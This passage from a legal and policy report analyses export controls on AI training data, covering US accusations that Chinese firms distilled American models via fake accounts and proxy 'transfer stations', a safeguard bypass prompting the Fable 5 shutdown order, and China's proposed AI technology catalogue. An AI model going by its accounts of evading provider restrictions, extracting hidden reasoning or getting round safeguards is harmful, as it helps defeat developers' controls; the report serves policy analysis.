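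Extending the doctrine to other weapons would be difficult. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues that agencies would need new, clear authority from Congress to classify AI research. Any restriction on dangerous text would also have to survive strict scrutiny, the First Amendment's most demanding test, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly written rule. Restrictions based on national security can meet that test. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on supporting terrorist groups that covered even training in peaceful conflict resolution.

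American courts have been more willing to accept restrictions on what software does. In 2008 an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court refused to dismiss the charges. A dataset of simulator readings is more like that software than like Morland's article, so a restriction on it would probably be easier to defend than one on a text dataset, though no court has decided such a case.

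Not all synthetic data about nuclear weapons is dangerous. CDO Magazine reports that Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for American warheads, built a classifier to detect worrying conversations about nuclear topics. It was 96% accurate in a test on 300 synthetic prompts, which protected the privacy of real users. A rule that restricted all synthetic text about nuclear weapons would obstruct such work.

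### Conventional weapons and the missing norm

The Arms Trade Treaty of 2013 is the main global treaty on sales of conventional arms, though neither the United States nor Russia is a party. It covers eight categories of arms, from battle tanks to small arms, along with their ammunition and any parts and components whose export lets the recipient assemble the weapon. The treaty does not require a licence for training data, because it has no category for technology and a dataset is not a part in any ordinary sense.

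The treaty can still affect a dataset that needs a licence for another reason. Its members assess whether the weapons they export could contribute to grave violations of human rights or the laws of war, and a government can apply the same criteria when a company asks to export data for a missile seeker. SIPRI also mentions every state's duty under the Geneva Conventions to "respect and ensure respect for" the laws of war, but this duty is very general and doesn't specify how accurately a system has to distinguish a soldier from a farmer before a government may supply its training data.

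Brockmann found that no convention or clear norm specifies which military uses of AI call for especially strict export controls. States have not agreed on how to treat weapons that select targets autonomously or systems that recommend targets to a commander. They also have not agreed on when training data deserves more caution than other dual-use technology. An official who learns that the vibration data is going to a secret nuclear programme will refuse the licence. But if a friendly army wants the tank pictures for a drone, the official has no international standard for deciding whether to refuse, approve or attach conditions.

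The catch-all controls have a similar gap. The EU's control on military uses applies only where the buyer's country or the destination is under an arms embargo, and its definition of military use fits datasets badly. The definition mainly covers items that a buyer incorporates into military equipment or uses as production, test or analytical equipment. A trained model's weights go into a weapon, but the images used to train it usually stay on a developer's computer. A government could argue that the data is effectively part of the model, though a company could fairly reply that the drafters had physical components in mind. For nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the same regulation covers any use "in connection with" their development, which plainly includes training a model.

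### The talks on autonomous weapons

States may now write part of the missing norm. According to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, UN members committed in the Pact for the Future to urgently advance discussions on lethal autonomous weapons and to continue assessing the risks of military AI. AFP reported in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed in Geneva on 21 November 2026 to begin work on an international instrument. The work should take two years.

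The parties decide by consensus, and some objected to the word "negotiate", so they agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. They did not settle whether it would be legally binding. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favour of binding rules. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from the United States and Russia, two of the countries most able to build such weapons.

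Julien Thoni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the process should establish which weapons humanitarian law forbids and which ones states can regulate. If the instrument banned some weapons and also banned helping anyone acquire them, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does, supplying a dataset for a banned weapon could become unlawful. If it listed forbidden uses, licensing officers could also check end-use statements against that list.

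Even so, the dataset would seldom show whether its use was forbidden. A drone that attacks tanks without human approval and one that waits for it can use the same detector, trained on the same pictures. The difference lies in the software that controls when the drone fires. Officials would have to ask what the buyer was building, and the buyer could remove the approval step after the sale.

### Has the focus on mass-casualty weapons hidden AI targeting?

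Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that governments have focused on the wrong danger. They write that debate about AI and proliferation has mostly concerned hypothetical help with weapons of mass destruction, while armies already use AI for intelligence, surveillance and choosing targets. They cite Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, three Israeli systems used in Gaza, where they say error-prone predictions based on personal data contributed to many civilian deaths.

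Their evidence includes a 2023 US executive order, which the government has since revoked, that required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but there was no special threshold for targeting. The French radar experiments, which used a single gaming graphics card, showed that a narrow recogniser can be militarily useful with far less computing, so a rule like this would never have applied to it.

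Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to pay more attention to training data. They argue that the hardware and software of AI systems are mostly familiar, and that one system differs from another in what it has learned. They suggest explicit restrictions on data for military intelligence, surveillance, command and several related purposes. They also want developers to keep personal data out of commercial models, because an enemy could use those models, or data extracted from them, to find and target people.

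The treaties and catch-all controls support their complaint about the imbalance, but their main remedy, removing personal data, would do little about synthetic datasets. TNO's tank pictures contain no personal data, so restrictions on such data would hardly affect the recognition of vehicles. A developer could also train a surveillance system on simulated people. The restrictions would still make it harder to target individuals, because an army that wanted to find a particular person would need real information about that person when it used the system.

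The restrictions that Khlaaf and colleagues propose on military data are more relevant to synthetic datasets, but very broad. One category, "Communications and Computers", could include data for an ordinary telephone network unless the rule also considered the buyer or the intended use. The researchers note that the US Munitions List may already cover some of the data they want to restrict. A government that followed their advice would have to decide which targeting uses it considers unacceptable. The states meeting in Geneva have only just begun to discuss that question as part of drafting an instrument.

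## Is training data obtained by querying a foreign model an export?

An American AI model's answer to a user in China can be an export, but it needs a licence only if it contains controlled information. Most of the answers that Chinese developers collect for training probably contain none. The developers still end up with a synthetic dataset that nobody sold them. The US government has been looking for other ways to stop this kind of distillation.

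### From prompts to a training set

A developer starts with a list of prompts, usually on subjects where its own model is weak. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and saves the answers. It then discards the wrong or repetitive ones, often using another model's scores, and fine-tunes its own model, the student, on the rest.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, gives several examples of Chinese teams training models on the output of US ones. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and translating them with a second OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 bilingual examples to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. Alibaba's researchers had GPT-4 and GPT-4o write training material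 in languages other than Chinese, then refined and scored it before training smaller Qwen models. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction was being able to pay for one expensive query and use the answer repeatedly.

A teacher model's reasoning can be more useful for training another model than its final answers, as DeepSeek's distilled models suggest, so many companies hide part of that reasoning. Google reported that during 2025 people with legitimate access systematically queried its models to learn how they reasoned.

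### The accusation against six companies

On 8 September 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint cybersecurity advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to the scale and the methods. They wrote that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok across millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. They said DeepSeek's purpose was "to generate synthetic training data".

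The agencies also described how the companies gained access. Some requests went through cloud providers and resellers that hide who the user is. Others went through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that helps Chinese users bypass American companies' geographic restrictions. Teams of developers shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. When an American company blocked one route, software switched to another. The Chinese companies also tested the quality of the answers in case the American company had started sending them worse ones.

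At least one detail in the advisory can't be right as written. The agencies list the American models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those came out in August and September 2025, and DeepSeek had released R1 that January. DeepSeek may have used the two models for later updates of V3, but then the dates are wrong. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so nobody needs a false account to query it.

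The agencies also wrote that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Fable 5 had been publicly available for less than three weeks in total when Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, because Anthropic had withdrawn it for part of June. That is long enough to collect answers and fine-tune a model on them. But Moonshot would normally have done most of the training for such a large model before Fable 5 came out, so the extracted data probably contributed to K3's fine-tuning and had little effect on its earlier training.

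The most precise figures come from Anthropic, one of the alleged victims. In February 2026 it reported roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, which it attributed to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts*. That is about 670 exchanges per account, and twenty times the 800,000 examples on which DeepSeek trained its smaller models. The training sets presumably had fewer than 16 million examples, since one task can take many exchanges and developers throw away bad answers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute, but no one else can count the accounts on its service. In an April memo quoted by ASIS International, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote of "tens of thousands of proxy accounts".

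### Beijing's reply, and how much distillation explains

China's commerce ministry responded the next day that the accusations had no factual or legal basis. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), the ministry called distillation a neutral method that companies everywhere use, and accused Washington of double standards because American developers also distil Chinese models. It also called the broad geographic restrictions in American user agreements unfair, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. The Next Web's *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* reports that Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, attributed China's AI development to self-reliance.

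The commerce ministry had taken a similar position in July, when American officials first threatened sanctions over Kimi K3. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a translation by Georgetown University's CSET research centre, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models but also argued that both countries use distillation. The two claims are compatible, though the argument that both countries do it would be most useful to the ministry if its denial were false.

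The charge of double standards is partly fair. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers build products on Chinese open models. But those models' licences generally allow this, while OpenAI restricts the use of its output to develop competing models and Anthropic forbids it without permission.

Officials from the two countries had already discussed the subject in Chengdu in July, AsiaOne reports. The Americans warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft. The Chinese side said it was open to acting against theft but made no concrete commitments. An American official familiar with the talks told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying distillation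 was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Distillation clearly helps, but the public evidence does not settle whether it is the main reason for the companies' progress. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, concedes that public information did not show how central distillation was to any particular lab. The agencies later called it the "critical core" of the six companies' development, but they inferred this largely from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A company can collect millions of answers and still owe most of its progress to something else.

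The evidence of military interest is better. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* found that Chinese researchers had published work on distillation methods that evade detection, much of it by people affiliated with the armed forces, the defence industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Chinese organisations are using or proposing to use distilled models for surveillance and for military and cyber operations.

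### When is an answer controlled technology?

The American definitions of "technical data" and "technology" do not depend on who or what produced the information. The late-2025 Just Security article *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* concludes that a model's answer can therefore need an export licence.

The Law Reform Institute, whose researchers wrote the article, tested this on models from four leading American developers. An expert who had done classification work for the State Department helped judge the answers. In at least one category of the US Munitions List, every model produced information that would probably count as technical data. The testers asked direct questions and did not try to bypass the models' safeguards, so a determined user could presumably get more. But they did not build anything from the answers, so some of the information may have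 been wrong. They kept the categories secret to avoid giving others a guide.

Just Security argues that a model's answers aren't public just because the model learned from the public web, so an AI company can't rely on this as a general defence. A model can combine scattered facts into instructions that nobody has published, and some of its training data may not meet the legal definition of public information, particularly under the ITAR. Sending an answer to one user also doesn't publish it.

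This argument is convincing for a missile schematic, but it applies to very little of what the agencies accuse Chinese companies of taking. Their list for DeepSeek includes legal specialisation, creative writing, coaching and the ability to act as an agent. Alibaba allegedly wanted better software engineering and customer service dialogue. Answers of this kind are not "required" for any weapon. Ten million of them may greatly improve a student model, but they become controlled technology only if the student is itself a listed item and the collection is required to develop it.

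A narrower campaign could be different. If a foreign missile company asked an American model for thousands of worked seeker designs and trained its own model on them, many of the individual answers would probably be technical data.

### Who would the exporter be?

Under the EAR, the exporter is the person in the United States with authority to "determine and control the sending of items" abroad. Just Security argues that when a user in Shanghai gets export-controlled information from an American model, the exporter is the company that built and runs the model, because it decides who gets an account and which safeguards to use. The user only receives the information. Civil liability for export violations is strict, so the company could be liable even if the user tricked the model.

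If Moonshot had used false accounts to extract controlled designs from Claude while distilling it, Anthropic would, oddly, have been the first party to break export law. American law can also punish people who cause a violation, but the authorities would have to find and reach them. Responsibility is harder to assign when an American reseller buys access to a model and forwards its answers to Beijing. The reseller has arguably taken over the decision to export them, and the AI company may not know that the reseller's customer exists.

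Even a company that accepted its responsibility would find it hard to comply. Deciding whether a piece of information is controlled can take an expert hours, and the result depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which users can lie about. Refusing all technical questions in controlled fields would make the model far less useful for legitimate research, because these fields include much of aerospace and advanced manufacturing. Chinese competitors may not face this problem, since China's draft export controls of October 2026 exclude access through websites and programming interfaces.

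Just Security recommends government guidance that focuses on the most sensitive technologies and does not require perfect filters. That would be a reasonable way to deal with dangerous answers, but it would do almost nothing about distillation, because a filter that blocks missile designs still lets through answers about mathematics and programming.

The Commerce Department's 2025 policy on "support" for training Chinese models applies regardless of what an answer contains, but only if the American company knows that the model will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The company is unlikely to know this about a developer that uses thousands of false accounts to hide even its name.

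### The June order against Anthropic

In June 2026 the Commerce Department avoided classifying individual answers by restricting access to whole models. On 12 June it told Anthropic to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The law firm HSF Kramer writes in *License to model* (2026) that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic had no way to give access only to American citizens, so it switched off both models for every customer.

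The government's concern was hacking, not training data. Fable 5 is essentially Mythos 5 with added safeguards, and someone had found a way around them. RANE's *Anthropic Export Controls Chill U.S. AI Industry* (2026) says that Amazon reportedly told the administration about the method, which made the White House worry about China's access. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*. On 26 June the government restored access to Mythos 5 for a limited group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models.

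The instrument was a directive to one company and added no entry to a control list. HSF Kramer compares this with the "is informed" letters that the Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell a particular exporter that a specific product now needs a licence. Nvidia received such letters in 2025 about products for China.

The directive treated a foreigner's use of the model as the export. This stretches an older rule, under which showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export". Someone who types a question into Claude sees neither its source code nor its weights. The government could argue that a model able to produce controlled technology releases that technology whenever a foreigner has access to the model. But given the Law Reform Institute's results, nearly every leading model would then need a licence. Anthropic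 cooperated and did not challenge the directive in court. Legion, a legal technology company, sued after its Canadian teams lost access.

The order showed that the government can cut off a hosted model within hours, which it cannot do with a dataset that a buyer has already downloaded. But it would be a crude measure against distillation. A developer would keep the answers it had already collected and could switch to another model (Anthropic's others remained available in June). A lasting version would require the company to check every user's nationality. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect this information, but transfer stations exist to supply accounts in someone else's name. Foreign businesses that suddenly lost access would also have good reason to choose a supplier outside the United States.

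### Contracts, sanctions and new laws

Terms of service cover distillation better than export rules do, because they can forbid training a competing model on any answer, but they are hard to enforce. An American company can close an account, but a lawsuit against a developer in China that bought access through a proxy is unlikely to achieve much. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers American computer fraud and trade secret laws probably inadequate too. One likely reason is that the AI company voluntarily sent the answers to an account it had approved, which makes it harder to argue that anyone broke in or stole a secret.

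Companies have therefore relied on technical defences. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which limited one way of extracting the model's reasoning. The three security agencies recommend going further by subtly altering the answers sent to suspected distillers, so that the dataset loses value. A company that did this would sometimes suspect the wrong customer, who would unknowingly get worse answers. American developers could find distillers faster by sharing information, but *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports that uncertainty about antitrust law has limited such sharing.

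Sanctions would target the companies accused of distillation rather than the models' answers. The milder option is to add the companies to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them. Zhou wrote that the government had not listed any of them for distillation by mid-October 2026. A listing would make it harder for them to buy American hardware and software, but it might not stop them from querying models, because ordinary answers may not count as items under the export regulations.

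Blocking sanctions under IEEPA, the emergency powers law, would prohibit all dealings with a company, including paid access to its models. The law's exception for "informational materials" would probably be less of an obstacle to these sanctions than it is for finished datasets, because a model's answer doesn't exist until the customer asks for it. Full blocking would also affect payments and hosting arrangements, and leave American firms that have built products on Chinese open models unsure of their legal position.

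Congress is considering a bill that could lead to both. Representatives Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar introduced the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act on 15 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it a week later by 43 votes to 0, according to The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The government would have 180 days to identify the foreign entities that extract capabilities from American models and the networks that supply them with false accounts. It would publish a list of the attackers. Officials would then vote on whether to add them to the Entity List, and the president could choose to impose blocking sanctions. *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion as leverage, since Washington could offer to withhold sanctions if a company stopped the extraction.

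The bill has not become law. In mid-November, *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) was still urging Congress to pass it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach three export control bills to the annual defence bill, but that all three concern chips.

A second proposal, the AI Cyber Defense Act of October 2026, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write voluntary standards for preventing distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. According to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and separate it from the ordinary sharing around open models. A definition that depends on the answers will be difficult to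 write, because a student's homework question and a distiller's prompt can be identical. False identities and coordinated accounts are easier to define, and the House bill's provision on account networks also targets them.

Sanctions on the six companies would not cover other developers who train on the output of those companies' models. Once a company such as DeepSeek publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model and collect its answers without an American account. A Chinese laboratory that has never queried Claude can therefore use those answers to train a model with abilities that came partly from Claude.

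## How does China control training data and the models trained on it?

Under Chinese law, data can itself need an export licence. Article 25 of the Data Security Law of 2021 applies export controls to data that belongs to a controlled item and bears on national security, national interests or China's international obligations. The Export Control Law of 2020 and the State Council's regulation on dual-use items, in force since December 2024, both count technical documents and other data relating to an item as part of that item. A dataset must therefore still be connected to a listed item to be controlled, as it must under the Wassenaar definitions.

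The commerce ministry has explicitly included simulated data in an export control. Announcement No. 62 of 2025 restricted exports of Chinese know-how in mining and refining rare earths, the metals in many motors and guided weapons, and in making magnets from them. It defined controlled technology to include design drawings, process parameters and "simulation data". A Chinese engineering firm that simulated a rare-earth refinery and sold the readings to a foreign company for training software to run one would have needed a licence. The definition has no equivalent of Wassenaar's "required" test, which might have exempted the sale. The announcement also covered unlisted goods, technology and services if the exporter knew they would substantially help rare-earth production abroad. China later suspended the announcement until 10 November 2026, according to CTILS's *Chambers Global Practice Guides*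 (2026), but the definition shows how broadly the ministry understands technical data.

Sellers of AI technology also have to consider an older system, the Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export, which the commerce and science ministries keep under the Foreign Trade Law. The law firm Han Kun (2026) describes the catalogue and dual-use licensing as parallel regimes that only partly overlap. Nobody may export a technology from the catalogue's prohibited part, and exporters need a licence for anything in the restricted part. The July 2025 version, translated into English in CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), already restricts a few AI technologies. One is personalised recommendation, which the ministries added in 2020 while ByteDance was under American pressure to sell TikTok.

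### Core data and important data

The Data Security Law also restricts data unrelated to any listed product. It classifies data by its importance to the country and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it would cause.

Core data, the highest class, is data that concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. Companies that break the rules on core data and harm national security can be fined up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and can face criminal charges. The law requires "stricter" management of core data but doesn't list core datasets or set out a procedure for exporting them.

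The next class down is important data. A State Council regulation defines it as data on particular fields, groups or regions, or of a certain precision and scale, that could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health if it leaked. Ministries and local governments draw up the detailed catalogues. A company may export important data after passing a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Since March 2024, companies have had to apply for an assessment on this ground only if the authorities have told them that their data is important or have published a description that covers it.

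Beijing's free-trade zone published one such description in August 2024. Han Kun reported at the time that AI training data was among its first five sectors, but the entries for cars reveal more about synthetic data. In 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2024版）* (2024), important data included geographic information and traffic flows for areas such as military zones, defence companies and government offices. A year later, 北京市政府's *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）* (2025) widened this entry. It adds street imagery and covers data that someone could combine and analyse to work out the sensitive information.

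A test based on what a buyer could infer works for synthetic data as well as for recordings. China could therefore treat the synthetic street scenes differently from the Wassenaar lists, under which they needed no licence. Scenes of an invented town built in a driving simulator would reveal no real place. But if the company had trained an image generator on recordings of Beijing's streets, and the generator reproduced a barracks gate and the shops opposite, the scenes might count as important data and need an assessment.

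The State Council's regulation on outbound investment, which took effect in July 2026, bars investors from exporting or using prohibited technologies "and related data" and requires permission for restricted ones, according to Zhong Lun's *中伦e简报* (2026). It also covers transfers through engineers posted abroad, remote guidance and training courses. A company could not avoid a restriction by opening a laboratory in Singapore and sending over the data and the people who know how to use it. Zhong Lun's *China’s Export Control Landscape in the First Half of 2026* adds that such data may need both export control clearance and a separate review under the Data Security Law.

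### How the October proposal came about

In December 2025 Meta announced that it would buy Manus, a company that had developed an AI agent in China and moved to Singapore a few months earlier. Chinese authorities blocked the purchase in April 2026. Nanfengchuang (2026), a Chinese magazine, argues that the case pushed the government to define more clearly which AI technologies may leave the country.

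By then officials were working on a new list. Yuyuan Tantian (2026), a commentary account linked to the state broadcaster, wrote that they started drafting it in the first half of 2026 and consulted research institutes, industry bodies and leading companies. Two lawyers who took part, Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, said the drafters had kept adjusting the technical criteria for AI as the industry changed, and had adopted many of the companies' suggestions.

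News of the consultation got out in July, around the release of Kimi K3. On a podcast, the research firm Trivium China discussed reported talks on export controls between the commerce ministry and Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (also known as Z.AI). It focused mainly on whether Chinese developers would still be allowed to publish their model weights.

### Announcement No. 48

On 16 October 2026 the commerce and science ministries published Announcement No. 48, a proposal to add 40 technologies to the catalogue. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 biomedicine. The ministries would ban exports of 14 technologies and require a licence for the other 26. They took comments until 15 November.

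The table gives the main AI entries as Nanfengchuang and Xinhua (2026), the state news agency, describe them.

| Technology | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models trained on China's core data | Models trained on important data; core technology of models that used at least 10²⁶ computing operations, have at least 2 trillion parameters or rank in the world's top ten |
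| Agents | High-performance agents mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Agents that can, for example, plan 20 or more steps or choose among 200 or more tools, at set success rates |
| Hacking | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps to find software vulnerabilities |
| Chips | None | Design technology for advanced processors and memory |
| Computing clusters | None | Technology for clusters of at least 10,000 accelerator chips |

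The Chinese proposal in the first row would require a licence to export a model, or ban its export, because of the data used to train it. This is the reverse of the Wassenaar lists, whose definitions mean that a dataset can need a licence because of the product it helps to develop. Yuyuan Tantian stresses that the proposal applies to models of any size.

The ban would be hard to enforce without the developer's cooperation. Officials can count a model's parameters from its weights, but they normally can't tell which files the developer used, so they would have to rely on the company's records. The published descriptions also give no minimum amount of restricted data. In theory, a model trained on trillions of words from the web and one restricted file might fall under the ban, though officials probably wouldn't apply it that strictly.

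The other criteria for models depend on scale or performance. The 10²⁶ figure also appeared in the American order of 2023. According to Nanfengchuang, Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion but meets the ranking criterion. That criterion is awkward for exporters because an unchanged model can drop out of the top ten, and so out of the controls.

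Size criteria also fail to cover much of the capability that small models can gain from synthetic data. The 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1 came close to R1 in mathematics, but its size is less than one-sixtieth of the proposed limit. A company could keep a restricted model at home and export a small one trained on its outputs, unless the small model was also good enough to rank in the top ten.

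### Is there an entry for datasets?

None of the entries described by the ministry, Nanfengchuang or Yuyuan Tantian covers a dataset or a method of generating training data. Any such entry would probably be in the information-processing group, which the ministry's public explanation describes in little detail. The two hacking technologies presumably belong to that group.

Training data could still come under control through its connection to a model. The licence requirement for the largest models covers their "core technology", and Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) uses the same phrase when describing the ban on models trained on core data. Officials could easily apply the phrase to weights or training code. They could also argue that it covers a carefully built synthetic dataset, since the choice of data strongly affects what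 a model can do. The argument would be stronger for the script and prompts that generated the data, because a method is closer to the ordinary meaning of technology.

China could also control training data through its outbound-investment rules. Once a model is in the catalogue, its training set could count as "related data" when a Chinese investor sets up a business abroad. The rules apply to investors, so they would not cover an ordinary sale to a foreign customer.

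### Online access and open release

According to the ministry's spokesperson (2026), the controls depend on whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. Installing a restricted model on servers abroad counts as an export, although a company that uses its own overseas cloud could get an automatic licence. Letting foreigners use the model through a programming interface, an app, a website or a subscription service does not count as an export, and neither does installing a lightweight version on a user's device.

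As a result, a foreign developer could send millions of questions to a restricted Chinese model and train its own model on the answers without anyone needing a licence under the catalogue. The ministry may have wanted to protect Chinese companies' sales abroad. It would also have been awkward to restrict distillation a month after defending it against the American accusations.

The spokesperson mentioned online access only for models in the restricted part of the catalogue, and a model trained on core data would be in the prohibited part. Online access to such a model might still be lawful under the catalogue because, by the spokesperson's general test, answering a foreigner's question does not move the model itself out of China. But if the model repeated core data in its answers, the company would be sending that data abroad and could break the Data Security Law.

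The controls would not cover technology already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. Nanfengchuang therefore expects little practical effect on the open versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, while ERNIE 5.0, whose weights Baidu has kept private, would not be exempt. A company releasing a restricted model for the first time would be exporting technology, but it would get an automatic licence almost as soon as it applied. The American EAR generally do not require an application for such a release.

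Automatic licences are available only for restricted technologies, so a company could not lawfully publish a model trained on core data. If it published one anyway before the revised catalogue took effect, the exemption for public technology might allow everyone else to pass the model on. The authorities could still punish the company for mishandling core data.

### The duty to register

One part of Announcement No. 48 applied from the day the ministries published it. Until the revised catalogue takes effect, anyone exporting a listed technology must first register the deal in a commerce ministry system. The duty covers:

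- selling the technology to a foreign owner, for example by transferring a patent;
- licensing it for use abroad;
- a change that puts the technology's owner under foreign control, as the Manus deal would have done;
- other kinds of export that the ministry specifies by notice.

The exporter gives the names of both parties, the destination, the technology, its intended use and the expected price. Exports already under way on 16 October are also covered. Yuyuan Tantian wrote that by 22 October DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing. The system seems to have caused these two companies little delay.

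Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is covered, according to the ministry's answers in 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). A company that sells datasets would probably conclude that it has nothing to register. The ministry could not easily change this by notice, because its power to add cases covers new ways of exporting listed technologies, and a new technology would need its own entry.

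### Selling a synthetic copy of core data

Suppose a Chinese company holds minute-by-minute records of how the national electricity grid operates, and officials have classed them as core data. The company trains a generative model on the records and uses it to produce ten years of readings for a fictional grid. It wants to sell the synthetic readings to a foreign firm that trains fault-detection software.

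The Data Security Law is the most likely obstacle. Under the law, a derived dataset neither automatically inherits nor automatically loses the class of its source, so its class should depend on what harm the synthetic readings could do. If the generator has memorised stretches of the real records, the company would still be selling core data. If the readings contain no real records but a buyer could use them to work out which substations are most critical to the country, officials could still reasonably treat the dataset as core data, or at least as important data that needs a security assessment. The Beijing list follows similar reasoning for streets, but it would not apply to a power grid.

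If the dataset reveals nothing about the real grid, the case for restricting it is much weaker. The company might then argue that no authority has told it the new dataset is important. That argument is risky if the company knows the source was core data, and a cautious company would ask the authorities first. Song Yanmin (2026), a legal scholar at the People's Public Security University of China, considers China's rules on cross-border flows of generative AI data incomplete, and derived datasets are a good example.

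The government can fall back on the Export Control Law even though ordinary grid readings do not relate to a listed dual-use item. The law's catch-all, which is much broader than the EU's, covers unlisted technology if the exporter knows, or should know, that it may endanger China's national security and interests. The commerce ministry can also notify the company directly that it needs a licence.

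Announcement No. 48 would probably not stop the sale, because the company is selling a dataset and the ban covers models. It might apply if the company sold the generator, which was trained on core data, but the company could argue that a small program for inventing grid readings is not a "large model".

The case is hardest if the company keeps the dataset, trains a large model on it in China, and licenses that model abroad. Read literally, the ban would not apply, because the model was trained only on synthetic readings. But any developer could then avoid the ban by passing core data through a generator first, so officials would have a strong reason to check where the readings came from. The published descriptions of the entry don't make clear whether it would cover this case. If the foreign firm instead bought the dataset and trained the model in its own country, the catalogue would not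 apply to the model, because nobody would have exported it from China.

Officials could at least investigate, because the grid company holds the original records, unlike the company that estimated a stealth aircraft's heat signature from public sources. Regulators could require the grid company to search the synthetic dataset for copied records, and to test what an expert could infer from the rest, before any of the data left the country.

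## Could a control-list entry for synthetic datasets be written and enforced?

The United States has written control-list entries for software that trains image-recognition networks and for the weights of large AI models, both of which are closely related to synthetic datasets. Neither entry now appears to be in force, but their wording shows which properties a drafter can define precisely and how exporters could avoid the definitions.

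### The American precedents

In January 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) created entry 0D521. Exporters needed a licence to send the software anywhere except Canada. The entry covered software specially designed to train a deep convolutional neural network, a common type of image-recognition model, to analyse geospatial imagery (such as satellite pictures) and point clouds, which are digital surface models made of coordinates. The software also had to do all of the following:

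- provide a graphical interface in which a user picks out objects such as vehicles or houses, to collect samples with and without the object of interest;
- adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the samples that contain the object, so that they vary less;
- train the network on both kinds of sample;
- find the object in new imagery by matching its rotational pattern with that of the samples.

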